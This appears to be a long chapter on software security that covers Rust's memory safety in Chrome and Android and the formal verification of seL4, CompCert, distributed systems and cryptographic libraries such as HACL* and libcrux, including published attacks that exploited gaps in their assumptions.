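Chrome's developers relied heavily on sandboxes and on isolating websites in separate processes. Processes use a lot of memory, and on Android each additional one makes the phone more likely to shut down other apps and tabs, so Chrome's network service still handled data from many sites in one large C++ component. Chromium's developers placed that component in what they call "the doom zone". Google's *An update on Memory Safety in Chrome* (2021) said that sandboxing, isolation and fuzzing were reaching their limits. In 2022 Google added MiraclePtr, which makes use-after-free bugs harder to exploit.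 SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that the number of use-after-free bugs fixed in Chrome had nevertheless risen. This is little evidence against MiraclePtr, which was not meant to reduce the number of bugs, but it does mean that programmers were still making the mistake.

### What a memory-safe language guarantees

Rust prevents the mistake in two ways. First, its compiler tracks which variable owns each piece of memory and must release it. Other code can borrow the memory, but at any one time the compiler allows either one borrower that may change the data or several that may only read it. It also rejects any borrow that could outlast the owner. Code that keeps using a buffer's address while other code may release the buffer, as in Edge, does not compile. Second, the compiler cannot always check array positions in advance, because an array's length often depends on the input, so it adds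 a check that stops the program if a position is out of range.

The Rust compiler's rules ensure that no input, including one constructed by an adversary, can make safe Rust code access memory it should not. Unlike test results, this guarantee does not depend on a distribution of inputs. It does assume that the compiler is correct and that any code exempt from its rules behaves as promised.

The guarantee also covers only memory errors. The British bank that did not link PINs to account numbers could have made the same mistake in Rust. A program that stops rather than access an out-of-range position has still failed, and an attacker who can trigger this repeatedly can shut the service down.

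### Android's change of language

Around 2019 the Android team began to favor memory-safe languages for new code, while leaving most of the existing C and C++ in place. It used Rust for low-level work that it would otherwise have done in C or C++, and Java and Kotlin elsewhere.

Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. The number rose slightly in 2023, when reports of all kinds were unusually high.

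The amount of Rust in Android grew over the same period. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported that about 21% of the new low-level code in that version was in Rust. Android then had about 1.5 million lines of Rust, and nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in any of it. By November 2025 there were about 5 million lines, and Google's own programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reported one known memory-safety vulnerability in the Rust code, which the team caught before release.

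One vulnerability in 5 million lines of Rust is 0.2 per million, while Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, 5,000 times as high. A single case gives only a rough estimate, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if they have found only a tenth of its vulnerabilities, the C and C++ figure would still be 500 times as high. Rust's guarantee, which covers all inputs, removed nearly all of a class of bug that decades of testing on samples of inputs had only reduced.

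### Does the old code need rewriting?

Google argues that it does not, because vulnerabilities in code that nobody changes become rarer with time. The argument uses the exponential lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. If λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability, the fraction still present after a years is

exp(−a/λ).

If vulnerabilities last 4.1 years on average, five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer of them per line than new code. With the 2.5-year average that Google uses for its own projects, it has 7.4 times fewer. Most vulnerabilities are therefore in recent code, so writing new code in a memory-safe language prevents most of them.

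Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and shifts its new code to a memory-safe language over ten years. In the simulation, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell steeply even though the amount of memory-unsafe code kept growing.

Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell faster than this explanation predicts. If its programmers had stopped writing C and C++ altogether in 2019, a vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years would have reduced the count from 223 to about 30 by 2024. The projected count was 36, even though they were still writing a great deal of C++. The change of language probably explains much of the decline, but something else must have contributed. Google suggests that its parallel efforts to make the C and C++ code safer also helped.

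The word "decay" can also mislead, because vulnerabilities disappear from old code only when people find and fix them. Measured lifetimes leave out any that nobody has found, and in 2026 AI searches found some of these. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. One Chrome flaw found with AI that year was 13 years old. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

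Old code may still have fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, and Google's argument requires only that. But Chrome evidently had many more left than the earlier rate of discovery suggested, and an attacker needs only one. Memory-safe new code is enough to reduce the number over time, but it does not protect the remaining C++ from an attacker with a better search tool.

### Other explanations

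Android's adoption of Rust was not a controlled experiment, and the programmers who chose Rust may be more careful or have easier tasks. Vander Stoep tried to reduce this problem by comparing changes of similar size within Google's Android team, where many people write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, the team had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Differences between programmers could plausibly explain gaps of this size, but hardly a 5,000-fold gap in memory-safety bugs. The team also used Rust for important code early on, including Keystore2 and the framework that runs virtual machines.

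Attackers might turn to logic bugs, which a memory-safe language does not prevent. Android's figures allow a rough check. In 2019, its 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities were 76% of the total, which implies about 70 of other kinds. In 2024, its 36 were 24% of the total, which implies about 114 of other kinds. Other vulnerabilities therefore increased by roughly 60%, but code that doubles every six years grows by almost 80% in five, so growth alone could account for the increase. The total number of vulnerabilities fell by about half over the same period.

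Google adds that memory-safety bugs tend to be more severe than others and easier to reach remotely, and that attackers use them more often. A determined attacker can still succeed with logic bugs, as FORCEDENTRY's sandbox escape showed.

Rewriting old code can introduce new errors, which is one reason Google prefers to leave it alone. Automatic translation may make rewriting more attractive. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) tested the translated programs with inputs that had exploited known vulnerabilities in the originals. None of the inputs still corrupted memory, but two could crash the program by making it call itself until it ran out of stack space, which safe Rust does not prevent. In one JavaScript interpreter, the translation also replaced the code that cleans up unused memory with a simpler scheme. This removed a group of bugs, but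 the new scheme never releases objects that refer to each other in a circle.

### Unsafe code

Rust programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which lets them handle raw memory addresses without the compiler's full protection. They need this to control hardware and to call code in other languages. About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C and C++ code, they would have produced about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the Android team had found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks, programmers isolate them, and reviewers read them with particular care.

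The one vulnerability was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible pages, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory, and an attacker could not have exploited it.

Rust programmers elsewhere have done less well. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) cites more than 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code and reports that programmers regularly misuse unsafe blocks. *RustMizan* (2026) cites earlier studies in which memory and concurrency problems made up almost two-thirds of reported issues in Rust. Neither figure accounts for how much code people have written, so they cannot show whether Rust is safer than C, but they show that Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on the underlying unsafe code being correct.

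In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported a serious memory-safety bug in a virtual machine monitor, the program that lets several customers' systems share one computer while keeping them apart. Its developers had used a memory-safe language, but a flaw in an unsafe operation let a malicious customer's system write into the monitor's memory. An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the monitor, though Mythos Preview failed to take control of the host.

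Carlini and colleagues did not name the program, but it was probably Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses to run customers' code. On the same day, AWS announced an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker and thanked Anthropic for reporting it (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026). The customer's system could trigger the bug by changing a virtual device's settings after switching it on, which an ordinary system has no reason to do. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom kernel, and the affected feature was off by default. AWS said that none of its services were affected.

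Firecracker's developers write it in Rust, and according to Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, it had been through audits, fuzzing and billions of runs in Amazon's service. Rust does not guarantee memory safety in unsafe code, so the developers had to rely on those methods there. They had much less code to check, because a stray write in Rust has to involve an unsafe block somewhere. But reviewers also need to read the safe code around those blocks, since a mistake there can break the conditions the unsafe code depends on.

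## Verified systems software under attack: seL4 and CompCert

Outside unsafe blocks, Rust's compiler guarantees memory safety for every input a program could receive. Formal verification can extend this kind of guarantee to everything a program does, using a computer-checked proof that the program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Two well-known verified programs are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a C compiler. Researchers have attacked or stress-tested both, which gives some evidence of where verified software still fails.

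### What a proof covers

A specification is a mathematical description of what a program should do, and the implementation is the code itself. People write a proof that the implementation behaves only as the specification allows, usually with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

Such a proof shows that no input can make the program violate its specification, so it covers an adversary's inputs as well as ordinary ones.

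This conclusion depends on several things outside the proof, which engineers call the trusted computing base. The specification has to capture what people want. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The mathematical models of the programming language and the processor have to be accurate. The proof checker and any code the proof leaves out have to work correctly.

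### The seL4 proof

A kernel has unlimited access to the machine, so a fault in it can undermine everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the jobs that need that access, such as dividing up memory, switching between programs and passing messages. Device drivers run as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a proof covering nearly all of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

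The seL4 team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines the effect of each request a program can make, but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the team generated it from a prototype written in Haskell. The C code is a fast version that programmers wrote by hand.

The proof shows that each more detailed description refines the one above it, meaning that it can do only what the one above allows. To prove this, the team defined when a state s of the detailed kernel matches a state σ of the abstract one. They then showed that whenever s matches σ and the detailed kernel can move from s to s′, the abstract kernel can move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. So if the two start in matching states, the abstract kernel can match any sequence of steps the detailed one takes.

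Most of the work went into proving invariants, facts that hold before and after every request. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type, which rules out use-after-free bugs. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and each had to hold for the whole kernel, because any piece of code might break it.

The seL4 proof assumes that a user program can change any memory it can reach, in any way, at any time, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no sequence of requests can crash the kernel, put it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

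Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Nine of those years went into general tools, and the team estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take about six. Changes to the kernel also take a lot of proof work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

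The project also compared proof with ordinary use on the same code. Before the team began proving the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification. In one case, the hardware returned 255 when no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for 0. Many of the defects could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

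This comparison somewhat favors proof, because the kernel was new and had few users. Years of use would have exposed more of the 144 bugs, though according to the theory of debugging, mainly those that ordinary programs trigger often.

### Later proofs and remaining assumptions

The 2009 proof showed that the code matched its specification, but a specification can be insecure. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, brings together later work that added proofs of security properties, including integrity and confidentiality, which mean that a program cannot change or learn data, respectively, without permission. Another proof showed that the machine code does what the C code specifies, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. A trapdoor like the one Ken Thompson inserted through his compiler would make this proof fail.

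The list of assumptions is short enough to read in a few minutes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, have no proof.
- **Boot code.** The proof starts once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state. This leaves out about 1,200 lines.
- **Hardware.** The processor has to work as its model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
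- **Direct memory access.** Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. They must be absent or behave properly, so the drivers that control them need proofs too.
- **Side channels.** The confidentiality proof covers only the ways of leaking information that the hardware model contains. The developers know that real processors have others, including timing.

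The seL4 project also warns that some properties are proved only for certain processors and configurations. For the confidentiality proof to apply, NICTA (2013), the Australian research center behind seL4, required users to turn off direct memory access and the delivery of device interrupts.

Sison (2026), one of the researchers working on the proofs, explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet fully proved that seL4's abstract specification matches its English reference manual. The hardest cases are requests that wait for another program to act, such as waiting for a signal. A programmer who relies on the manual is therefore partly assuming, without proof, that it matches the specification.

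### Attackers inside the drone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether software with such proofs would withstand real attackers. In its HACMS program, researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests.

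A "red team" of professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle, along with its source code and design documents. They first attacked the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of the new code in a language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or not authenticated. The red team spent another six weeks attacking it and could not break in. This version did not yet use seL4.

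In the next phase the quadcopter had two computers, one to fly the aircraft and one to handle communications and flight plans. On the second, seL4 kept the partition containing the security-critical code separate from one that ran Linux with an unverified camera program. The Boeing team set up the helicopter in a similar way.

The red team now also received full administrator control of the Linux partition, as though they had already broken into it. They could run any code there, and they destroyed the camera program during a flight, but they could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flying of either vehicle. In February 2017, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the helicopter flew a routine mission autonomously with the new software while under cyber attack.

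The red team's report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credited the final systems with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but also found remaining vulnerabilities. Some came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. One aircraft left the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the program. Users had also misunderstood what some of the tools guaranteed.

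Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, emphasized the attacks that failed, while Draper's report covers more vehicles and a later assessment. The accounts are compatible, since the red team did not report breaking seL4's separation but found other ways to make vehicles misbehave.

### Leaks through timing

seL4's proofs leave out timing, which became a more serious problem in 2018, when researchers disclosed processor flaws such as Spectre. Processors keep recently used data in caches, small and fast memories that programs share. Suppose one program holds a secret and seL4 forbids it to communicate with a second program, the spy. The spy fills the cache with its own data and waits. When the first program runs, it pushes some of that data out, and which data it pushes out can depend on the secret. The spy then reads its data again and measures which parts have become slow to load.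 Neither program has touched the other's memory, so the kernel has met its specification throughout.

Spectre made such leaks easier to exploit. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded can stay in the cache. An attacker can use this to make a program leak secrets that it would never read in correct execution.

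Sison's group is developing a defense called time protection. The kernel either gives each program its own part of a cache or clears the cache when it switches programs. Clearing takes longer if the previous program left more to clear. Because that difference could itself leak information, the kernel then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

This requires help from the processor. In earlier experiments, the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instructions to clear many of their internal memories, so some leaks were impossible to close. Software can overwrite a cache by loading known data, but the group could not prove that this works without knowing exactly how the cache chooses what to discard. With ETH Zürich, the group now has a processor, based on the open RISC-V design, with the missing instructions.

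The proof that seL4 closes these leaks was still unfinished when Sison presented the project in July 2026. Liang (2025) worked on one step in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, which was to show that if the Haskell version of the kernel stays within its assigned part of memory, the C version does too. Even a completed proof will apply only to processors with the required instructions.

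### CompCert and random C programs

A mistake in a compiler can break a program whose source code is correct. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert together with a proof of semantic preservation, which means that the compiled program behaves only in ways that the source program allows. Each of the compiler's more than ten steps has its own proof that it preserves the program's meaning, so the whole chain does too. The compiler and its proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years, according to Fisher and colleagues. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard free compiler, at its usual optimization setting.

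The guarantee applies only to source code that has a defined meaning. C leaves many operations undefined, and a compiler may do anything with a program that performs one. In Google's Native Client sandbox, a routine rewrite introduced an undefined operation, so the compiler removed a safety check. A proof of semantic preservation would not have prevented this.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard, so each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. They took any compiler that disagreed with the majority to be wrong, and they never saw a case in which the majority was wrong.

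Testing with Csmith led to reports of more than 325 compiler bugs in three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. All 11 compilers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In each of the five commercial compilers, Csmith found both kinds of error within a few hours.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in the part that first reads the source code, the front end, which had no proof at the time. In one of them, CompCert compiled a comparison between −1 and a value that is always 0 or 1. It treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large number, so −1 was no longer the smaller of the two.

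The other two bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory. The model did not include this limit, so CompCert produced distances that did not fit, and the assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected them. CompCert's proof was correct for the modeled processor, which differed slightly from the real one. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

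The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version of CompCert and found no wrong code. This is strong evidence about the verified part, because they had designed Csmith to target the optimizing steps, which CompCert's proof covers and where they had found many of the other compilers' bugs. It is weaker evidence about the front end, since Csmith does little to test unusual ways of writing C. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal models of C and the processor are right.

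### Where bugs in verified distributed systems were

A distributed system is a group of computers that act as one service and keep working when some of them fail. The rules that keep the computers in agreement are notoriously hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems whose developers had proved that the code implements such rules.

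| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its shim used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. When the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data.

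In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of the data it requested. The server ran the second command, and later requests returned the wrong data. An ordinary client has no reason to put a line break in a name.

The tool bugs were more surprising. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it missed the message that the prover had crashed and reported any program as verified, even one with a false assertion. The prover did crash on some machines, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

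IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice if the network duplicated it. Its developers did not accept that this was a bug, and they disagreed with Fonseca and colleagues about what the consistency guarantee required.

Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 bugs in the corresponding protocol code, with at least one in each system. They attributed the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can fail only if programmers make both a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools that hides it.

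### Small programs with few attackers

Nearly every failure in these cases came from an assumption, a specification or an interface with unverified code. This could be because proofs work, or because these are small programs that few people have tried to attack. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) raises the related question of whether verification is practical only for a few expensive, life-critical projects.

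Size explains part of the result, because seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines and would have fewer bugs than Linux even without a proof. But the 160 defects found in its C code show that small size alone was far from enough. The compilers are also a useful comparison because the researchers tested them all with Csmith, which found that even the small Tiny C Compiler generated wrong code.

The lack of attackers is a more serious objection. HACMS gave professionals the source code and a foothold inside the system, but only for six weeks at a time, while people have been attacking Linux and Chrome for many years. Six weeks without a break-in would be weak evidence for an ordinary program, but it counts for more here because the proof already gives good reason to expect no implementation bugs. Bishop and Bloomfield showed how much a trouble-free record adds to confidence in that situation. The number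 of bugs found in the verified distributed systems is less informative. Fonseca and colleagues warned against comparing it with the number in unverified systems, which have far more features and users.

The distribution of the bugs is better evidence than their number. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none. Most of the bugs they did find were in the interface code, which was typically only a few hundred lines long. They concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in the operating systems and other underlying software.

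Proving everything correct is not yet feasible. Fisher and colleagues put the limit for this kind of proof at around 100,000 lines of code, and cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. The HACMS approach avoids much of this work by verifying a small core and using it to contain everything else, which is close to what Anderson had hoped for. It protects only what the core separates, so although the red team could not affect the flight, an attacker who wanted to sabotage the camera would have succeeded.

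## Verified cryptography: correct code, attacked assumptions

Few people have tried to break seL4 or CompCert, but attackers have studied cryptographic code for decades. It protects payments and private messages for much of the world, and one small mistake can expose a secret key.

Cryptographic code also suits proof unusually well. *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of work on verified replacements for the software that secures web connections. It points out that a cipher has a short mathematical definition, usually in a published standard, so people agree on what the code should compute. The code is small enough to prove correct, and engineers optimize it so heavily that mistakes are easy to make. Poly1305, a method for detecting tampering with messages, does its arithmetic modulo 2^130 − 5. A specification of that arithmetic takes six lines, but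 fast code splits each number across three machine words and postpones the carries between them.

### An error in one multiplication in 54 million

OpenSSL 0.9.8g made an arithmetic mistake on the elliptic curve P-256, which web servers use to agree on keys with browsers. Calculations on this curve use remainders modulo the prime

p = 2^256 − 2^224 + 2^192 + 2^96 − 1.

After multiplying two 256-bit numbers, OpenSSL used a shortcut to reduce the product to a much smaller number S with the same remainder modulo p. It then wrote S as t + c × 2^256, where t has 256 bits and c is a carry between −4 and 6. Subtracting c × p leaves t + c × Δ, where Δ = 2^256 − p is less than 2^224. The result nearly always fits in 256 bits, but when it did not, OpenSSL dropped the extra bit and returned a wrong answer.

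For a positive c, this requires t to lie within c × 2^224 of the top of its range, which is at most 6/2^32 of that range. A negative c causes a similar error when t is close to zero. In *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack*, Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues put the total chance at less than 10 × 2^−29 (about one in 54 million) per multiplication.

OpenSSL's tests used random numbers and missed the bug. A connection takes a few thousand multiplications, so fewer than one honest connection in 10,000 would fail, and retrying would normally work. The bug was reported in 2007 and treated as a minor functional fault. OpenSSL fixed it in the next version, but Debian and Ubuntu kept shipping the old one.

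Brumley and colleagues then found a pattern for choosing two numbers whose product was expected to come out wrong every time, and used it to steal a server's private key. During a connection, the client sends a point on the curve, and the server multiplies it by its secret number, working through the secret's digits from the most significant one. An attacker who knows the first few digits looks for a point that triggers the bug only if the next digit has a particular value. If the connection fails, the guess was right. Recovering the whole key took 633 connections. The attack requires a server that reuses its secret number, which OpenSSL did by default for as long as the program ran.

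### What HACL*, EverCrypt and Fiat-Crypto prove

Between the start of 2016 and late 2017, OpenSSL announced 11 vulnerabilities in its core cryptographic code. Six were memory errors, three leaked secrets through timing and two were wrong calculations with large numbers. *HACL∗* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) presented a library with proofs against these three kinds of flaw, covering memory safety, secret independence and functional correctness. Functional correctness means that the code computes what the standard prescribes on every input, including inputs like those Brumley and colleagues constructed. Secret independence means that the code never branches on a secret value or uses one to choose a memory address, because either would make its running time depend on the secret.

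To add an algorithm, a programmer first transcribes the standard into F*, a language designed for proofs, then writes a fast version in a restricted part of F* that resembles C. F* checks that the two agree on all inputs, with help from an automatic solver called Z3. Secret numbers have a separate type that does not offer comparison or division, so F* rejects code that branches on a secret. Finally, a tool called KaRaMeL translates the fast version into readable C. Anyone who relies on the proof must therefore trust F*, Z3, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and the transcription of the standard. The team tested its specifications on published examples to catch transcription errors.

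EverCrypt combines C code from HACL* with faster assembly code, which its developers proved correct with a related tool, Vale. It chooses the fastest version that the processor supports, and both versions provably compute the same function.

Fiat-Crypto covers less of each algorithm. Given a prime such as the one for P-256, it generates code for arithmetic modulo that prime, along with a proof that the code is correct. The OpenSSL bug was in this kind of code.

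Fiat-Crypto, HACL* and EverCrypt are all in wide use. *The Last Mile* (2019), a study of fast verified cryptography, listed Chrome and Android among the products that run Fiat-Crypto. Firefox takes about 17 algorithms from HACL*, and the Linux kernel uses EverCrypt's code for the curve Curve25519 in WireGuard, its virtual private network. Python adopted much of HACL* after researchers found a buffer overflow in Python's SHA-3 hash function that only an input of about four gigabytes could trigger.

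### Fewer errors in the code

HACL* has been in use for nine years. According to Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular kinds of machine. Bhargavan reported no errors in the 135,000 lines of C and assembly that the proofs cover.

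He helped write HACL*, so he is describing his own work, though Firefox and Linux developers have also reviewed and tested the code. The comparison with OpenSSL's 11 vulnerabilities is somewhat unfair, since OpenSSL supports many more algorithms.

Curve25519 is a closer comparison. In 2017 researchers published a much faster implementation that used new Intel instructions. Mozilla and WireGuard's developers were interested until testing exposed several bugs. The Everest team started from the same design, proved its own version correct, and produced the fastest implementation then available. While Ahman and colleagues were verifying OpenSSL's previously unverified assembly code for the cipher AES-GCM, one of them spent two days convinced that it failed in a corner case, and then proved that it worked.

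### Timing after compilation

Source code that is secret-independent can compile to a program that is not. To choose between two values without branching on a secret, a programmer can compute both and combine them arithmetically. A compiler may recognize this pattern and replace it with a faster branch. The program's results stay the same, so even a proof like CompCert's, which covers those results, would not rule out the change. Bhargavan acknowledged that libcrux, a newer library he works on, has this problem. He advised people who worry about side channels to talk to the developers before using it.

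Checking the final machine instructions removes the need to trust the compiler. The Everest team wrote a program that tracks where secrets go in the team's assembly code, and proved that any code the program accepts never uses secrets to decide branches or compute memory addresses. In the process, the team found that some OpenSSL code left secret data in memory after it finished running.

The processor can still leak a secret through timing, because many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Several implementations of Kyber, a key-agreement method designed to withstand quantum computers, divided a secret-dependent number by 3,329. In an attack called KyberSlash, researchers used the timing of these divisions to recover keys. HACL*'s type for secrets rules out such divisions.

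The rules of secret independence do not prevent GoFetch, an attack on Apple's M-series processors published in 2024. To save time, these processors predict which data a program will need next. If a value in memory looks like an address, the processor may load whatever is at that address. An attacker can send inputs that make an intermediate result look like an address only if a guess about the key is right, and then check whether the processor loaded anything. The program follows the rules throughout because it never uses the secret as an address.

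### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, which secured most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, begins each connection with a four-message exchange in which the device and the access point agree on a fresh session key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that each side knows it is dealing with the other.

Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without contradicting the proof. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which the device computes from the session key and the packet's number. If the device uses the same key and number twice, it produces the same stream, and an eavesdropper who knows what one of the two packets contains can cancel out the stream and read the other.

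The device installs the session key when it receives the third message, then sends the fourth to confirm. If the fourth message is lost, the access point sends the third again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted their packet numbering. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point could cause this at will by blocking the fourth message.

"A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS" (2005) modeled how the two sides agree on a key, but not when a device installs it. The security argument for the encryption assumed that no packet number repeats under the same key. Both results were sound, but neither covered key installation, the step between them. Vanhoef and Piessens's attack, KRACK, never reveals the session key, the only secret that the 2005 proof covered.

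Some versions of Android and Linux were more vulnerable because, as a precaution, they erased the key from memory after installing it. The second time, they installed a key of all zeros, which let an attacker easily decrypt the traffic. The fix was simply to make devices refuse to install the same key twice.

Radio noise alone sometimes destroys the fourth message, so devices probably reused packet numbers for years in ordinary use. Their owners had no reason to notice, because the connection still worked.

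Proofs have also exposed flaws in protocols before release. According to Ahman and colleagues, analyses of drafts of TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, found several attacks, which its designers then blocked. One gap remained in the mode where the parties share a key in advance. The protocol does not tie the key to its holders' identities, so if more than one client and one server share it, an attacker can reflect a machine's messages back to it.

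### Bugs in libcrux

Cryspen, a company Bhargavan co-founded, develops libcrux, a Rust library that includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These US standards, for agreeing on keys and signing messages respectively, should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM is the standardized form of Kyber. Cryspen's programmers write Rust directly, and a tool called hax translates it into F* for the proofs.

In November 2025 a user reported that libcrux gave wrong outputs on some machines. According to *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the bug caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's post-quantum encryption. The bug was in unverified fallback code for processors that lack a certain instruction. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced it, and that the machines he tested on never ran that code.

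In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the consulting firm Symbolic Software, published further vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. One resembles the WPA2 flaw. hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so it reused numbers with the same key. Few ordinary sessions would send that many messages.

Bhargavan replied on February 12 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The same day, Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, reported three in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). One was in the specification of a step in ML-KEM that multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2^d, and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, half of 3,329, apparently copied from the function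 above it, which does divide by 3,329. With d = 1, the specification turned 0 into 832, when the correct answer is 0. Another specification left out a required transformation. The third bug was a false lemma (a supporting statement in a proof) that numbers of up to 12 bits fit into a single bit.

The Rust code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong, so an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the error. Kobeissi argued instead that a completed proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong definition. The errors survived because nobody had checked those proofs. By default, the build system accepted proofs in certain modules unchecked, and Kobeissi found no automated run that changed this setting. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed these modules as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must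 pass verification again before the developers accept it, which is hard to reconcile with Kobeissi's finding.

Kobeissi eventually counted 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He found the same kinds of failure in the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library, although the two organizations differed greatly in how they documented and reran their proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) argued that hax can also distort a program while translating it, in which case a valid proof would apply to slightly different code.

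The two sides still disagree about how serious the problems are. Kobeissi, who sells security reviews and so has an interest in the dispute, accuses Cryspen of marketing unverified code as verified. Bhargavan says that libcrux is a young library whose repository records what each proof covers. Cryspen has fixed several of the problems, and its advisory, listed in the GCVE (2026) vulnerability database, credits Kobeissi with reporting two of them.

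### The mathematics underneath

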